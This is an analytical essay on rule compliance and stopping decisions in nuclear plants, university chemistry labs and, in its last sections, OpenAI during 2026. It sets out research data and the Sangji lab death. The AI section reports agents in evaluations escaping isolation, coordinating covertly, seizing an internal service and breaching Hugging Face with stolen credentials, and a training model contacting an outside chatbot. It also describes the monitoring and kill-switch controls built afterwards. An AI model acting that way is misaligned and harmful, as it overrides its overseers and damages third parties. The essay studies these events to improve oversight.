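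Correcting procedures quickly has limits, even if Bourrier is right about its effects. In *Facteurs organisationnels*, Bourrier (2003) argues that operators at Chernobyl, the Soviet plant where a reactor exploded in 1986, regularly broke safety rules because they had few resources, spare parts were rationed, and they took pride in meeting deadlines. An engineer who could rewrite a procedure in minutes would not have been able to supply the parts they lacked.

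The later article also describes a dispute over whether perfect compliance is desirable. Some specialists argue that a system with no departures from procedure is fragile, because its operators lose their sense of where the limits are. Their position is closer to seeing rules as resources than as limits. Bourrier takes their argument seriously but thinks managers still need to look for harmful departures. She also warns that an organisation can suppress initiative so completely that it stops functioning. People at A1 and A2 partly avoided the choice between obedience and judgement, because they could adapt a procedure as long as they did it openly.

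Her explanation is plausible and fits other cases, such as the motorway contractor whose hard-hat rule stayed in force long after workers had found it impractical. But descriptions of three plants are not enough to show that quick correction was the main reason staff followed procedures, or that it would have the same effect elsewhere. Bourrier complained in 2003 that the field lacked studies comparing different industries and countries.

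### A survey of 63 American nuclear sites

A much larger study compared 63 nuclear power sites in the United States, 97 per cent of those in operation, but looked at safety culture instead of how plants changed their procedures. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, used a survey from the summer of 2010. The organisers invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site, and 48 per cent responded, giving 2,876 usable responses. One of the two missing sites opted out because it was preparing for another review.

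The final questionnaire had 60 statements, such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". Respondents rated their agreement on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.61. Morrow and colleagues compared each site's average with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

The table shows some of the correlations, which can range from −1 to 1. A negative figure here means that sites with better survey scores tended to have fewer problems.

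| Performance measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety concerns that staff reported to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Inspection findings linked to human performance | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| Workplace accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The overall survey score correlated most strongly with chemical impurities in 2011, at −0.45, which means the two measures shared about 20 per cent of their variation. The weakest correlation was with workplace accidents in 2010, where there was essentially no relationship. That fits the experience at Texas City, where a low injury rate was a poor indicator of the risk of an explosion.

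Thirteen of the 22 correlations with the overall score were statistically significant, compared with about one expected by chance. The performance measures overlap, so the 13 results are not independent, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The survey scores seem to reflect something about how well a site runs.

The study is less informative about whether staff follow procedures. Inspectors' findings about human performance, which can include cases of people ignoring a procedure, had one of the weaker correlations with survey responses, and in 2011 the correlation was too weak to rule out chance. Some results also changed sharply between years. The correlation between ratings of training and unplanned shutdowns was −0.46 in 2010 but −0.09 in 2011.

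The survey also measured "questioning attitude", including whether staff promptly report conditions that could affect safety. Sites with lower scores on this had more people taking concerns to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with correlations of −0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011. Morrow and colleagues suggest that staff go to the regulator when they have less confidence in their plant's own way of resolving problems. This bears indirectly on Bourrier's argument, because a crew that expects no response to a complaint about a procedure might lose confidence in the same way. However, the survey did not measure how quickly plants corrected procedures.

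### Which came first

Managers who take safety seriously could make a plant run better, but a plant that runs well could also lead its staff to rate their managers more highly. People who have just been through several emergency shutdowns and extra inspections have good reason to give their plant a lower score. Money could affect both performance and ratings, since a plant that can afford new equipment and enough staff may have fewer faults and more contented workers, whoever is in charge.

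The 2011 figures are slightly better evidence of cause, because the survey came first. But a plant with problems in 2010 was likely to have some of the same problems in 2011, and the analysis did not adjust for this. Morrow and colleagues say that their study cannot establish cause and recommend repeating the survey over several years. Two of the three researchers worked for the NRC and the third for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry body that owned the survey data. Both organisations promote safety culture, so the researchers deserve credit for their caution.

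A site's average can also hide a good deal of disagreement. The published ratio of variation between sites to variation within them was 3.71, with an average of about 46 respondents a site. These figures give a rough estimate of how much of the variation in individual scores came from differences between sites:

(3.71 − 1) ÷ (3.71 + 46 − 1) ≈ 0.06, or 6 per cent

The other 94 per cent was between people at the same site. Rank may account for some of it. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* reports that managers almost always have a more favourable view of safety culture than the people who do the work. A plant manager who sees only the average could miss a crew that has stopped reporting faulty procedures.

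Researchers have since studied safety culture and performance at American nuclear waste clean-up sites. EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors, explains that study to readers without a research background in its *Interpretive Guide* (2023). To test Bourrier's explanation directly, researchers would instead have to record how long each plant takes to correct a procedure and have observers count how often crews depart from it in the meantime.

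## University laboratories: scientists' status and safety rules

A university laboratory is run by a principal investigator, usually a professor, who raises its money, chooses its research and hires its staff. The principal investigator often writes the laboratory's procedures too, whereas a mechanic who found a faulty instruction at the two American nuclear plants that Bourrier studied had to get it changed before carrying on. Much of the laboratory's work is new, as it is for AI researchers, so there may be no standard instruction for it, and outsiders can find it hard to judge the risks.

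The safety staff who inspect university laboratories rank well below the professors whose work they check. Huising and Silbey (2013), in *Constructing consequences for non compliance in academic laboratories*, argue that high status and work that outsiders struggle to understand shield professors from the consequences of breaking safety rules.

### Inspection records from 236 laboratories

In *Rank Has Its Privileges* (2022), Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey tested whether higher-status scientists run laboratories with more safety violations. They used records from 2006 to 2010 for 236 laboratories in nine departments of a large research university in the eastern United States. Inspectors visited twice a year, used the same form throughout, and sent each principal investigator a list of faults to fix. They recorded 5,057 violations, an average of 6.6 per laboratory per year. Of the principal investigators,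 182 had tenure (a permanent post) and 54 did not.

Laboratories run by tenured scientists had about 2.3 more violations a year than the others. The gap was 2.9 after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the scientist's age, department and publications and the number of people in the laboratory. When they also adjusted for research funding, the effect of tenure disappeared and funding predicted violations instead. Basbug and her colleagues still present tenure as a predictor in their conclusions, but their results better support funding as the predictor.

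The effect of funding was modest across most of the range. The researchers measured it on a logarithmic scale, with a coefficient of 0.664, so the expected difference between two otherwise similar laboratories is:

- Twice the funding: 0.664 × ln 2 ≈ 0.5 extra violations a year
- Ten times the funding: 0.664 × ln 10 ≈ 1.5 extra violations a year

The best-funded laboratories differed more from the others. The researchers also compared each laboratory with itself in different years, and estimated that a laboratory had 5.6 more violations a year when it was in the top 5 per cent for funding than when it was in the bottom half. Few laboratories can have moved between those groups in five years, so this estimate is probably based on very little data. A simpler version of the comparison gave a result that could be due to chance (p < 0.10).

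The link between grant money and violations is weak evidence that powerful scientists care less about safety. A scientist who wins a large grant may buy more chemicals and equipment, which gives inspectors more to find fault with. In their main analysis, Basbug and colleagues adjusted for the number of people in the laboratory but not for the amount of hazardous material.

The researchers counted all violations together, from untidy benches to mismanaged chemical waste, faulty fume hoods and missing safety glasses, so the best-funded laboratories could have been more dangerous or merely messier. They also counted each year's violations without tracking whether anyone had repaired a particular fault, so the evidence that the same problems recurred comes mainly from interviews.

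### How scientists answered the inspectors

Basbug and colleagues drew on 105 interviews with the university's safety staff, who described three ways some high-status scientists avoided dealing with an inspection report. Some denied that the rules had anything to do with safety in their laboratory. Others accepted that a rule applied but disputed the finding, for example saying that an experiment did not require lab coats. Still others delegated the repairs to a student or technician and took no further interest.

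One professor's laboratory had the same safety faults for several years. When a departmental committee stepped in, he said he had kept receiving the findings but "didn't think they were important". He then began to ask questions and the laboratory improved a little, though the safety coordinator still had to prod him. When another coordinator emailed a professor a list of faults under his own name, "it really hit the fan" because the coordinator was not a member of the faculty.

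These accounts come from people whose advice the scientists had ignored, and the researchers did not interview the scientists for their side. Basbug and colleagues also stress that persistent offenders were a small group.

If a laboratory kept failing inspections, the university sent a series of letters. In the third, it threatened to close the laboratory and warned that it would have to tell any federal agency funding the work. According to the safety staff, laboratories always responded positively to this letter. Yet the university had never closed a laboratory for safety violations, only for financial misconduct or scientific fraud. The scientists evidently could fix the faults once their research was at stake, so lack of time or knowledge cannot have been their main obstacle.

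### Getting compliance without formal power

Most safety staff could not rely on threats. *Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) describes how some safety staff won cooperation at "Eastern University", a pseudonym for an American research university with more than 500 laboratories. Researchers observed its staff from 2001 to 2007. It may be the same university that Basbug and colleagues studied, since Silbey worked on both projects and the safety systems are very similar.

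In 1999 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recorded more than 3,000 violations at Eastern in five days. Both the EPA and the university considered all of them minor except one, which was that inspectors could not work out who was responsible for what. The university agreed to build a new safety system and made scientists formally responsible for their own laboratories. It also hired coordinators to inspect the laboratories and persuade researchers to correct problems.

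The coordinators had some experience of laboratory work but less technical knowledge than the university's existing safety specialists, who mostly ignored them. The coordinators' checklist included whether people stored chemicals "appropriately" but did not define the word. Scientists wanted clear answers, and a coordinator who could not give them lost credibility.

One recurring question was what researchers could pour down the sink. The coordinators compared notes at weekly meetings and found that the specialists had given conflicting advice. They asked anyone who might know more, including scientists, plumbing staff, other universities and one coordinator's spouse. They learned that one building had once treated its own waste water and that some buildings from the 1960s had tanks to neutralise acid, though later renovations had removed or disconnected some of them. Scientists who had moved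 to other buildings kept their old habits and taught them to younger colleagues, many of whom believed that a machine in the basement would purify whatever they poured away.

These scientists were breaking the rules because of a misunderstanding, and a stricter inspector could have punished them without correcting it. The coordinators got the university to put stickers above laboratory sinks, listing 11 categories of substance that could go down the drain. Researchers had to bottle everything else for collection. The specialists objected that no single list could suit every laboratory. The coordinators agreed, but thought a cautious rule that everyone could follow would improve compliance overall. They planned to allow exceptions where the plumbing justified them.

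Huising and Silbey call this approach "relational regulation". The coordinators aimed to keep practice close to the rules instead of demanding perfect compliance, and gave scientists reasons for each instruction. Sometimes this took a lot of patience. Basbug and colleagues describe a department head who repeatedly failed to do his online safety training. A coordinator sat beside him for two hours while he completed it, and he suggested better ways to handle biological waste.

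Besides tact, the coordinators needed time, freedom to ask questions, and pressure from outside inspectors. They had few scheduled duties, so they could investigate, and their managers let them question anyone. The EPA was due to return, and a city inspector had recently emptied a building because its corridors were obstructed. Scientists feared that an evacuation would ruin their experiments, so they had a reason to listen to a coordinator who could help them avoid one.

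In the seventh year, the EPA found Eastern compliant and lifted the agreement. This is reasonable evidence that the system worked, although Huising and Silbey did not count violations before and after. The university had also spent a lot of money on it. If Basbug and colleagues did study the same university, even these coordinators had trouble with some of its best-funded scientists.

### The death of Sheharbano Sangji

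On 29 December 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was working with tert-butyllithium, a liquid that catches fire on contact with air. She was drawing about 53 millilitres into a 60-millilitre plastic syringe when the plunger came out. The liquid ignited on her hands and synthetic sweatshirt, and she died of her burns 18 days later. She had worked for Patrick Harran, a chemistry professor, for less than three months.

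The most detailed account comes from Baudendistel (2009), in *Investigation Report*, which he wrote as a criminal investigator for Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety regulator. He found failures at several stages:

1. **General training.** UCLA gave graduate students a two-hour safety session but gave Sangji, an employee, no general safety training.
2. **Training for the task.** Harran said that Paul Hurley, a more senior researcher, had trained her, but Harran had never checked. Hurley could not recall giving her any formal training and did not think he had ever read the supplier's instructions.
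3. **Clothing.** She was not wearing a lab coat, and purchase records did not establish that UCLA had ever issued her one. Colleagues told investigators that most of them did not routinely wear coats either, and that Harran knew this and did not enforce the rule.
4. **Inspection.** On 30 October, a UCLA safety inspector found people in the laboratory working without coats, gloves or eye protection. Sixty days later, on the day of the fire, the problem remained.

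Harran and the university disputed much of this. Harran told investigators that he always reminded people to wear lab coats and had never seen Sangji working at the fume hood without one. Kevin Reed, a UCLA vice chancellor, said Sangji was a trained chemist who had done the experiment safely before and had chosen not to use the available protective gear, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report faults professor, UCLA in death of lab assistant* (2012).

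Her previous job makes it harder to attribute the missing coat to her own choice. For a few months in 2008 she had worked at Norac Pharma, a chemical company that gave her five lab coats and required staff to wear them at all times in its laboratories. Her supervisor there demonstrated each new task, then watched her repeat it, and she never worked in the laboratory without more experienced chemists present. This account comes from the company, which had an interest in looking careful, but the company's routine was very different from the one at UCLA.

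### Who could make scientists comply

UCLA's written policy gave principal investigators primary responsibility for safety in their laboratories but did not require them to take safety training. The safety office was responsible for monitoring compliance. Its director, James Gibson, told Baudendistel that inspectors could close a laboratory if they saw something serious, but he could not recall them ever doing so. William Peck, who managed the inspections, said the office had no enforcement authority and its findings were basically recommendations. If a scientist failed to fix a problem, the inspector issued another report and might tell the director if the problem was serious.

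A professor has little reason to fear inspections when the people running them disagree about whether they can enforce a rule. Harran was also a valuable recruit. UCLA had appointed him to an endowed chair that July, with $3.2 million to set up his laboratory.

The professor's status cannot be the whole explanation, because the problem went far beyond his laboratory. Baudendistel concluded that the safety office knew staff in virtually all of UCLA's laboratories routinely worked without lab coats and regarded this as "part of the culture". He also found two earlier fires or explosions that had injured researchers who were not wearing coats. The safety office's weak authority over scientists in general explains this pattern better than one professor's privileges.

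### What the legal action changed

Cal/OSHA fined UCLA $31,875 in May 2009, and the university decided not to appeal, according to the student newspaper, the Daily Bruin (2009). In December 2011, prosecutors charged Harran and the university's governing board, the Regents, with three felony counts each. The Los Angeles Times reported that these were thought to be the first charges in the United States over an accident in an academic laboratory. Harran faced up to four and a half years in prison.

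Prosecutors dropped the charges against the Regents in 2012, after the university accepted responsibility for conditions in the laboratory and agreed to a safety programme. According to Metroforensics (2018), a blog that reprints press reports, most of the programme required the university to follow the labour code it was accused of breaking. Harran reached an agreement with prosecutors in 2014 and avoided a trial. By 2015 his professional standing had recovered enough for other scientists to nominate him as a fellow of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, but the association dropped the nomination after Sangji's family objected.

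By early 2012, the case had led UCLA to make inspections more rigorous, issue more fire-resistant coats, improve training in air-sensitive chemicals and set up a Center for Lab Safety. UCLA had introduced some of these measures before prosecutors filed charges, so the death and the first investigation probably influenced the university as much as the threat of prison did.

Providing lab coats does not ensure that people wear them. In October 2009, about nine months after the fire, Gibson told Baudendistel that protective equipment was still "an ongoing struggle" and that numerous researchers did not require it if they thought the risk was minimal. UCLA's list of reforms does not include how many people wore coats before and after. Basbug and colleagues' records from the other university cover periods before and after the fire, but the published analysis adjusts for the year without reporting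 whether violations fell. These sources therefore do not show whether the case led to a lasting improvement in scientists' safety practices.

### Do general rules fit new work?

Many scientists object that general safety rules fit their work badly. They may also see the rules as a threat to their independence, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *The Clash of Professional Autonomy and Regulatory Compliance*. The objection about fit is partly supported by the experience at Eastern, where even the university's own specialists had to look at the particular building before they could say how many feet of clear space a corridor needed.

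Scientists also seem to adapt rules with some care. *Co-opting regulation*, based on 17 months of observation in a bioscience laboratory, describes how they use their judgement to combine safety rules with expert practice. Basbug and colleagues summarise research which found that scientists followed legal rules strictly when a hazard threatened all of the following: people, the environment, their experiments and trust between colleagues. When only some of these were at risk, they decided case by case. They might therefore bypass a rule when a hazard could injure a junior colleague but was unlikely to spoil the experiment.

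The objection does not explain what happened at UCLA. Harran described the reaction as a "standardized protocol", and the missed precautions were ordinary. The supplier's instructions called for a needle at least a foot long, so that the user could clamp the bottle upright, but Sangji's needle was about two inches long. Chemists also generally use a syringe with twice the capacity they need, and hers was almost full.

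A general rule about lab coats might still not have been enough. When a colleague tried to smother the flames with his coat, it caught fire. Discover's *Death in the Lab* reports that Harran believed a cotton coat was sufficient for this chemical, but the supplier's instructions specified a fire-resistant one. Gibson said UCLA had no specific requirements for protective clothing in that experiment at the time.

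UCLA's safety manual required each principal investigator to write procedures for the hazardous chemicals in the laboratory, including the clothing to wear. Harran had the authority to write a rule that fitted the work, but he had not done so. He first told investigators that his staff followed the supplier's bulletin as their procedure, but later admitted that it was only a "general reference" and that researchers passed their knowledge of the chemical on to one another.

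## AI developers: warnings and stop decisions in 2026

In the summer of 2026, staff at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had to decide whether to halt tests of new AI models. The company had no settled procedure for some of the things those models were doing, a gap much like the one in Patrick Harran's laboratory.

The tests were evaluation runs that measured how well the models could hack. Developers often switch off some safeguards for such runs. OpenAI ran the models as agents, which work through long tasks by themselves using software tools. The agents got past the isolation that should have kept them off the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

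In August, OpenAI published a technical report that included an account, with dates, of what its staff noticed and decided. The security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate key findings, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed how the models had behaved. Their review did not cover staff decisions, so the account of those is essentially OpenAI's own. It is still useful evidence because it includes several facts that embarrass the company.

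### From the first warning to the breach

The last column of the table is a judgement based on OpenAI's account.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did | State of the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using forbidden internet access and exchanging messages with other agents | OpenAI describes no response | Missing or unclear |
| 27 June | An alert about suspicious network activity, which they traced to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required | Unclear |
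| 5–6 July | Agents had taken administrator control of a shared internal service | Opened a security incident, took the service offline and rebuilt it | Apparently followed, but too narrow |
| 7 July | They had blocked the weaknesses they knew about | Restarted the hacking evaluations | Missing or unclear |
| 19–20 July | A new alert, then evidence that matched Hugging Face's own investigation | Stopped the evaluation and informed Hugging Face | Followed, after a delay of some hours |

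OpenAI already had a plan for responding to safety incidents, but in August it conceded that agents' behaviour did not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It said it would add a protocol for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend. The team that noticed the agents in May may therefore have had no obvious person to tell.

The decision on 27 June is harder to explain, because the responders had worked out which evaluation was responsible and that its agents were communicating through a shared service. OpenAI gives no reason for the responders' advice. One possibility is that activity resembling an attack looks normal during a test of hacking skill, so staff need a clear statement of where the test ends. Road gangs at the British motorway contractor had a similar problem because of its motto.

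On 5 July, responders acted quickly by the standards of ordinary computer security. They had a rebuilt service running about five and a half hours after opening the incident, and OpenAI told the software's supplier about the flaw the next day. But the leaders of the incident response did not realise that the agents had been communicating or why it mattered, although responders had found this out eight days earlier. They were treating the incident as a software fault, but what the models were trying to do was also a problem.

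The restart on 7 July looks like the weakest decision of the five. Staff now had proof that agents had taken over an internal system, and waiting would only have delayed their work. Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by a route that nobody at OpenAI knew about. Some of this criticism is hindsight, since staff had closed every route they did know about. A rule that allowed a restart only once the models had stopped trying to escape would probably have prevented this one, whereas a rule that only required staff to fix the known faults would have allowed it.

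Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert at 12.03 pm UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 5.37 pm, more than five and a half hours later. On 20 July, the responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

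The model kept running after one evaluation was stopped. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version. To halt a model quickly, a company therefore needs to know everywhere the model is running.

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Nothing in its account shows an employee knowingly breaking a written rule between May and July, whereas the pilots of the private jet at Bedford skipped a check that their employer required. OpenAI's leaders were still responsible for making sure that on-call staff had a usable rule.

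### The new response rules

The August report also sets out how staff should respond to such warnings in future. Some of these measures were already in use, and OpenAI was still developing others.

1. Monitoring software examines a model's written reasoning and its actions. When it finds concerning behaviour, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.
2. For the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff at any hour. They have the option of ending the run.
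3. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
4. A scale of severity will determine which behaviours staff must escalate and how they should respond.
5. The protocol will specify who decides on stopping work, isolating systems, telling affected outsiders and approving a restart.

The 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want a run to continue, whereas NASA managers put it on the engineers who wanted to delay the Challenger launch. Staff should pause a run even when they think the alert is much more likely to be false than real. If nine of every ten unresolved alerts proved to be false, staff would pause ten runs to catch one real problem.

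This trade-off is sensible if a pause takes a few hours and a real problem could become another incident like Hugging Face. The rule will be harder to sustain if false alarms are frequent, because colleagues who keep losing work may press for a higher threshold. It also depends on someone classing the alert as severe. The severity scale is meant to include unauthorised coordination between agents, so it should cover a case like the one on 27 June, but staff may disagree about how serious a particular case is.

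OpenAI says its newer monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but a page would not have been enough. Staff had received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the run continue.

Naming who may approve a restart addresses the decision of 7 July. Making someone responsible for telling outsiders about incidents could matter as much. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June, but the authorities did not hear about it until September. OpenAI may itself have discovered the breach late, in which case faster notification would have required better monitoring.

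### The alert of 20 September

Less than a month after OpenAI announced these rules, its staff had to respond to another severe alert. A model in a training run had got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi* gives the times from OpenAI's incident report:

- 9.50 am: the model received a reply from outside.
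- 10.02 am: the monitoring system raised an alert of the highest priority.
- 10.05 am: a member of staff acknowledged it.
- 12.34 pm: the run ended.

Detection was fast, and a person acknowledged the alert within three minutes. If the 30-minute limit began then, staff should have paused the run by 10.35 am unless they had shown the alert to be false. The run continued for almost two hours after 10.35 am.

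The system should have shut the run down automatically but did not. Origo's *Aggasztó dolgot művelt az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája, inkább leállították* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether staff were supposed to stop the run by hand. Evidently, nobody had turned the written expectation of a pause into a clear instruction for the person on duty. An automatic stop can make this worse, because people may rely on it, much as the tow drivers at Minot relied on another crew's check.

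OpenAI then stopped training, testing and running its most capable models with tools until it had checked its fixes. It also abandoned the affected training run and planned a new one. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. The pause was OpenAI's second in three months. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported the earlier one in August, when the company also moved resources towards safety.

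In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks whether that job still has permission to continue. Once a person or monitoring system cancels that permission, the job stops receiving output from the model within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests. Any job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case, a written argument that the work is safe enough to run.

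This removes much of the dependence on individual researchers' code, which changes often and might not respond to an order to stop. It would not by itself have solved the problem on 20 September. Control Room would have stopped the model before 10.36 am if the person on duty had given the order at 10.35, but it would have made almost no difference if that person had still waited until 12.34 pm. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* also distinguishes between detecting a problem and deciding to intervene. It notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have led to a stop.

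By 18 November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company is clearly more willing to stop work after an incident than it was. It has given less evidence about how its staff now handle an ambiguous warning before any harm is visible, the situation they faced on 27 June.

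### Warnings that employees say executives set aside

Other OpenAI employees besides the on-call staff had also seen signs of trouble. According to a late-September New York Times report carried by DT Next, two employees wrote to top executives months before the Hugging Face attack because they worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures.

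The Times saw messages in which the employees raised these concerns, but it is unclear from the article whether its reporters also saw the executives' reply or relied on the employees for it. Both employees were anonymous because they lacked permission to speak. They also said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months and that managers had dismissed those concerns or acted too slowly. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright and disclosed the lawsuit in the article.

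OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took safety concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged a "need to move faster" on security, and said OpenAI had slowed some development. He did not address the particular exchange in his answer.

The employees seem to have been right about the gap in monitoring. According to OpenAI's own technical report, the company had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work rather than on research such as evaluations. It is less certain whether executives knowingly accepted the risk to protect a release date, because the evidence for their motive comes from two people who disagreed with them.

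Some outside researchers also had trouble getting their warnings heard. The security company Hacktron found a way into OpenAI's systems in July. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, wrote to Hacktron's researchers that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September a nonprofit found that its report of a serious flaw had stalled in the official reporting programme. The report reached the right engineers only after one of the researchers contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. OpenAI fixed the flaw.

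Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) summarises further claims that Reuters reported in November. Five unnamed people said that employees' security concerns had reached executives and the board. Most were about access to company secrets, but the sources also said that researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of each change. OpenAI answered that it kept its most sensitive projects in separate systems and regularly checked its internal tools. One source said that in August the company had moved about a quarter of its production engineers to security work. Some of the same people could have spoken to both news organisations, so the two reports may draw on fewer than seven independent witnesses.

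Similar complaints go back several years. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models follow human intentions, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). An article in The Atlantic, based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees, described a breach of procedure. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* reports that before the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, it discovered he had not been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the protocols of the company's Deployment Safety Board. That account is second-hand, and Slashdot does not explain what the breach involved.

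OpenAI's leaders have also acted on warnings when doing so had drawbacks for the company. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by thezvi, describes a separate case in which the company took an internal model offline after it misbehaved and built new safeguards before using it again. An employee wrote that this had slowed the company's work. At the end of September, OpenAI decided not to release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. These cases make it hard to argue that executives always put the schedule first. But OpenAI made both decisions when evidence of trouble was already strong, whereas the employees in the Times report were asking for protection in advance.

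### David Robinson's resignation

In October David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, made the criticism under his own name in an Atlantic essay titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". In three and a half years at the company, he had helped to write its framework for managing severe risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. He argued that OpenAI was failing to take enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

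He mainly criticised "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought this approach would effectively guarantee failures, and that AI developers had far less redundancy than nuclear power or aviation. He felt he should have stayed and fought for change, but found this nearly impossible at the speed the company was working.

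An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when necessary. The pauses in August and September support the claim about pausing, but it is difficult to accept that OpenAI keeps its models' capabilities within what it can safely manage, because in July its controls failed to contain some of its models' actions.

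Robinson wrote that people needed to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture, as quoted in Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. He was well placed to judge how launches affected safety work, but his public account is a general argument about the company, and the decisions in June and September also had more specific causes. On 20 September, the person on duty apparently did not know whose job it was to stop the run. A more cautious culture might have led that person to stop it anyway, but a clear instruction would have been simpler and more reliable.

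Culture better explains why such gaps lasted. Staff at a company that moves quickly from one launch to the next have little time to write a procedure for a problem that has not yet caused harm. Robinson considered the incidents typical of the industry because people in it work quickly and flexibly. If he is right, OpenAI could rewrite its response rules and still be unprepared for the next unfamiliar problem.

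### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three researchers on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that reviewed it.

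The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI suspected a leak about the design of its models after a news site described one of them. In September, its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The team found that some had exchanged disappearing Signal messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help examine the agents' records. Greenblatt and the three deny leaking confidential information.

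The two sides disagree about why OpenAI dismissed them:

- Korbak says that the company told him in person that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and gave him nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning.
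- Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He had permission to discuss a proposal on monitoring with Greenblatt, and says he removed company secrets before sharing it.
- Wang says that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.
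- OpenAI says that all three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and did so more than once. It says that Signal was not an approved channel but was not the only reason, and that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem.

OpenAI's research leaders said they had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, in a 9 October statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said there had been a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but gave no details and said they generally kept employment matters private.

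Outsiders cannot tell from the evidence public so far which account is right. OpenAI may have found something serious that it has good reason not to publish. The researchers' accounts are specific, but the researchers are defending their reputations. A company can also have a legitimate reason to dismiss an employee who has been an inconvenient critic.

The dismissals could discourage warnings even if OpenAI's account is true, because colleagues have to judge the risk of speaking up from what they can see. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. That is second-hand testimony from an interested party, and OpenAI's leaders say critical debate happens there every day. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* describes an open letter in which the three dismissed employees asked OpenAI to keep working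 with outside researchers and to protect open discussion. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

The most useful proposal to come out of the dispute is Korbak's call for clear rules on how staff may deal with outside assessors. An employee whose job is to brief an outsider needs to know which subjects and channels the company allows. Anthropic, a rival developer that makes the Claude models, set such a rule in its October agreement with METR. Staff should share information with METR's people except in listed categories, including model design. OpenAI may have had equally clear rules, as it claims, but it has not published the ones it says the researchers broke.

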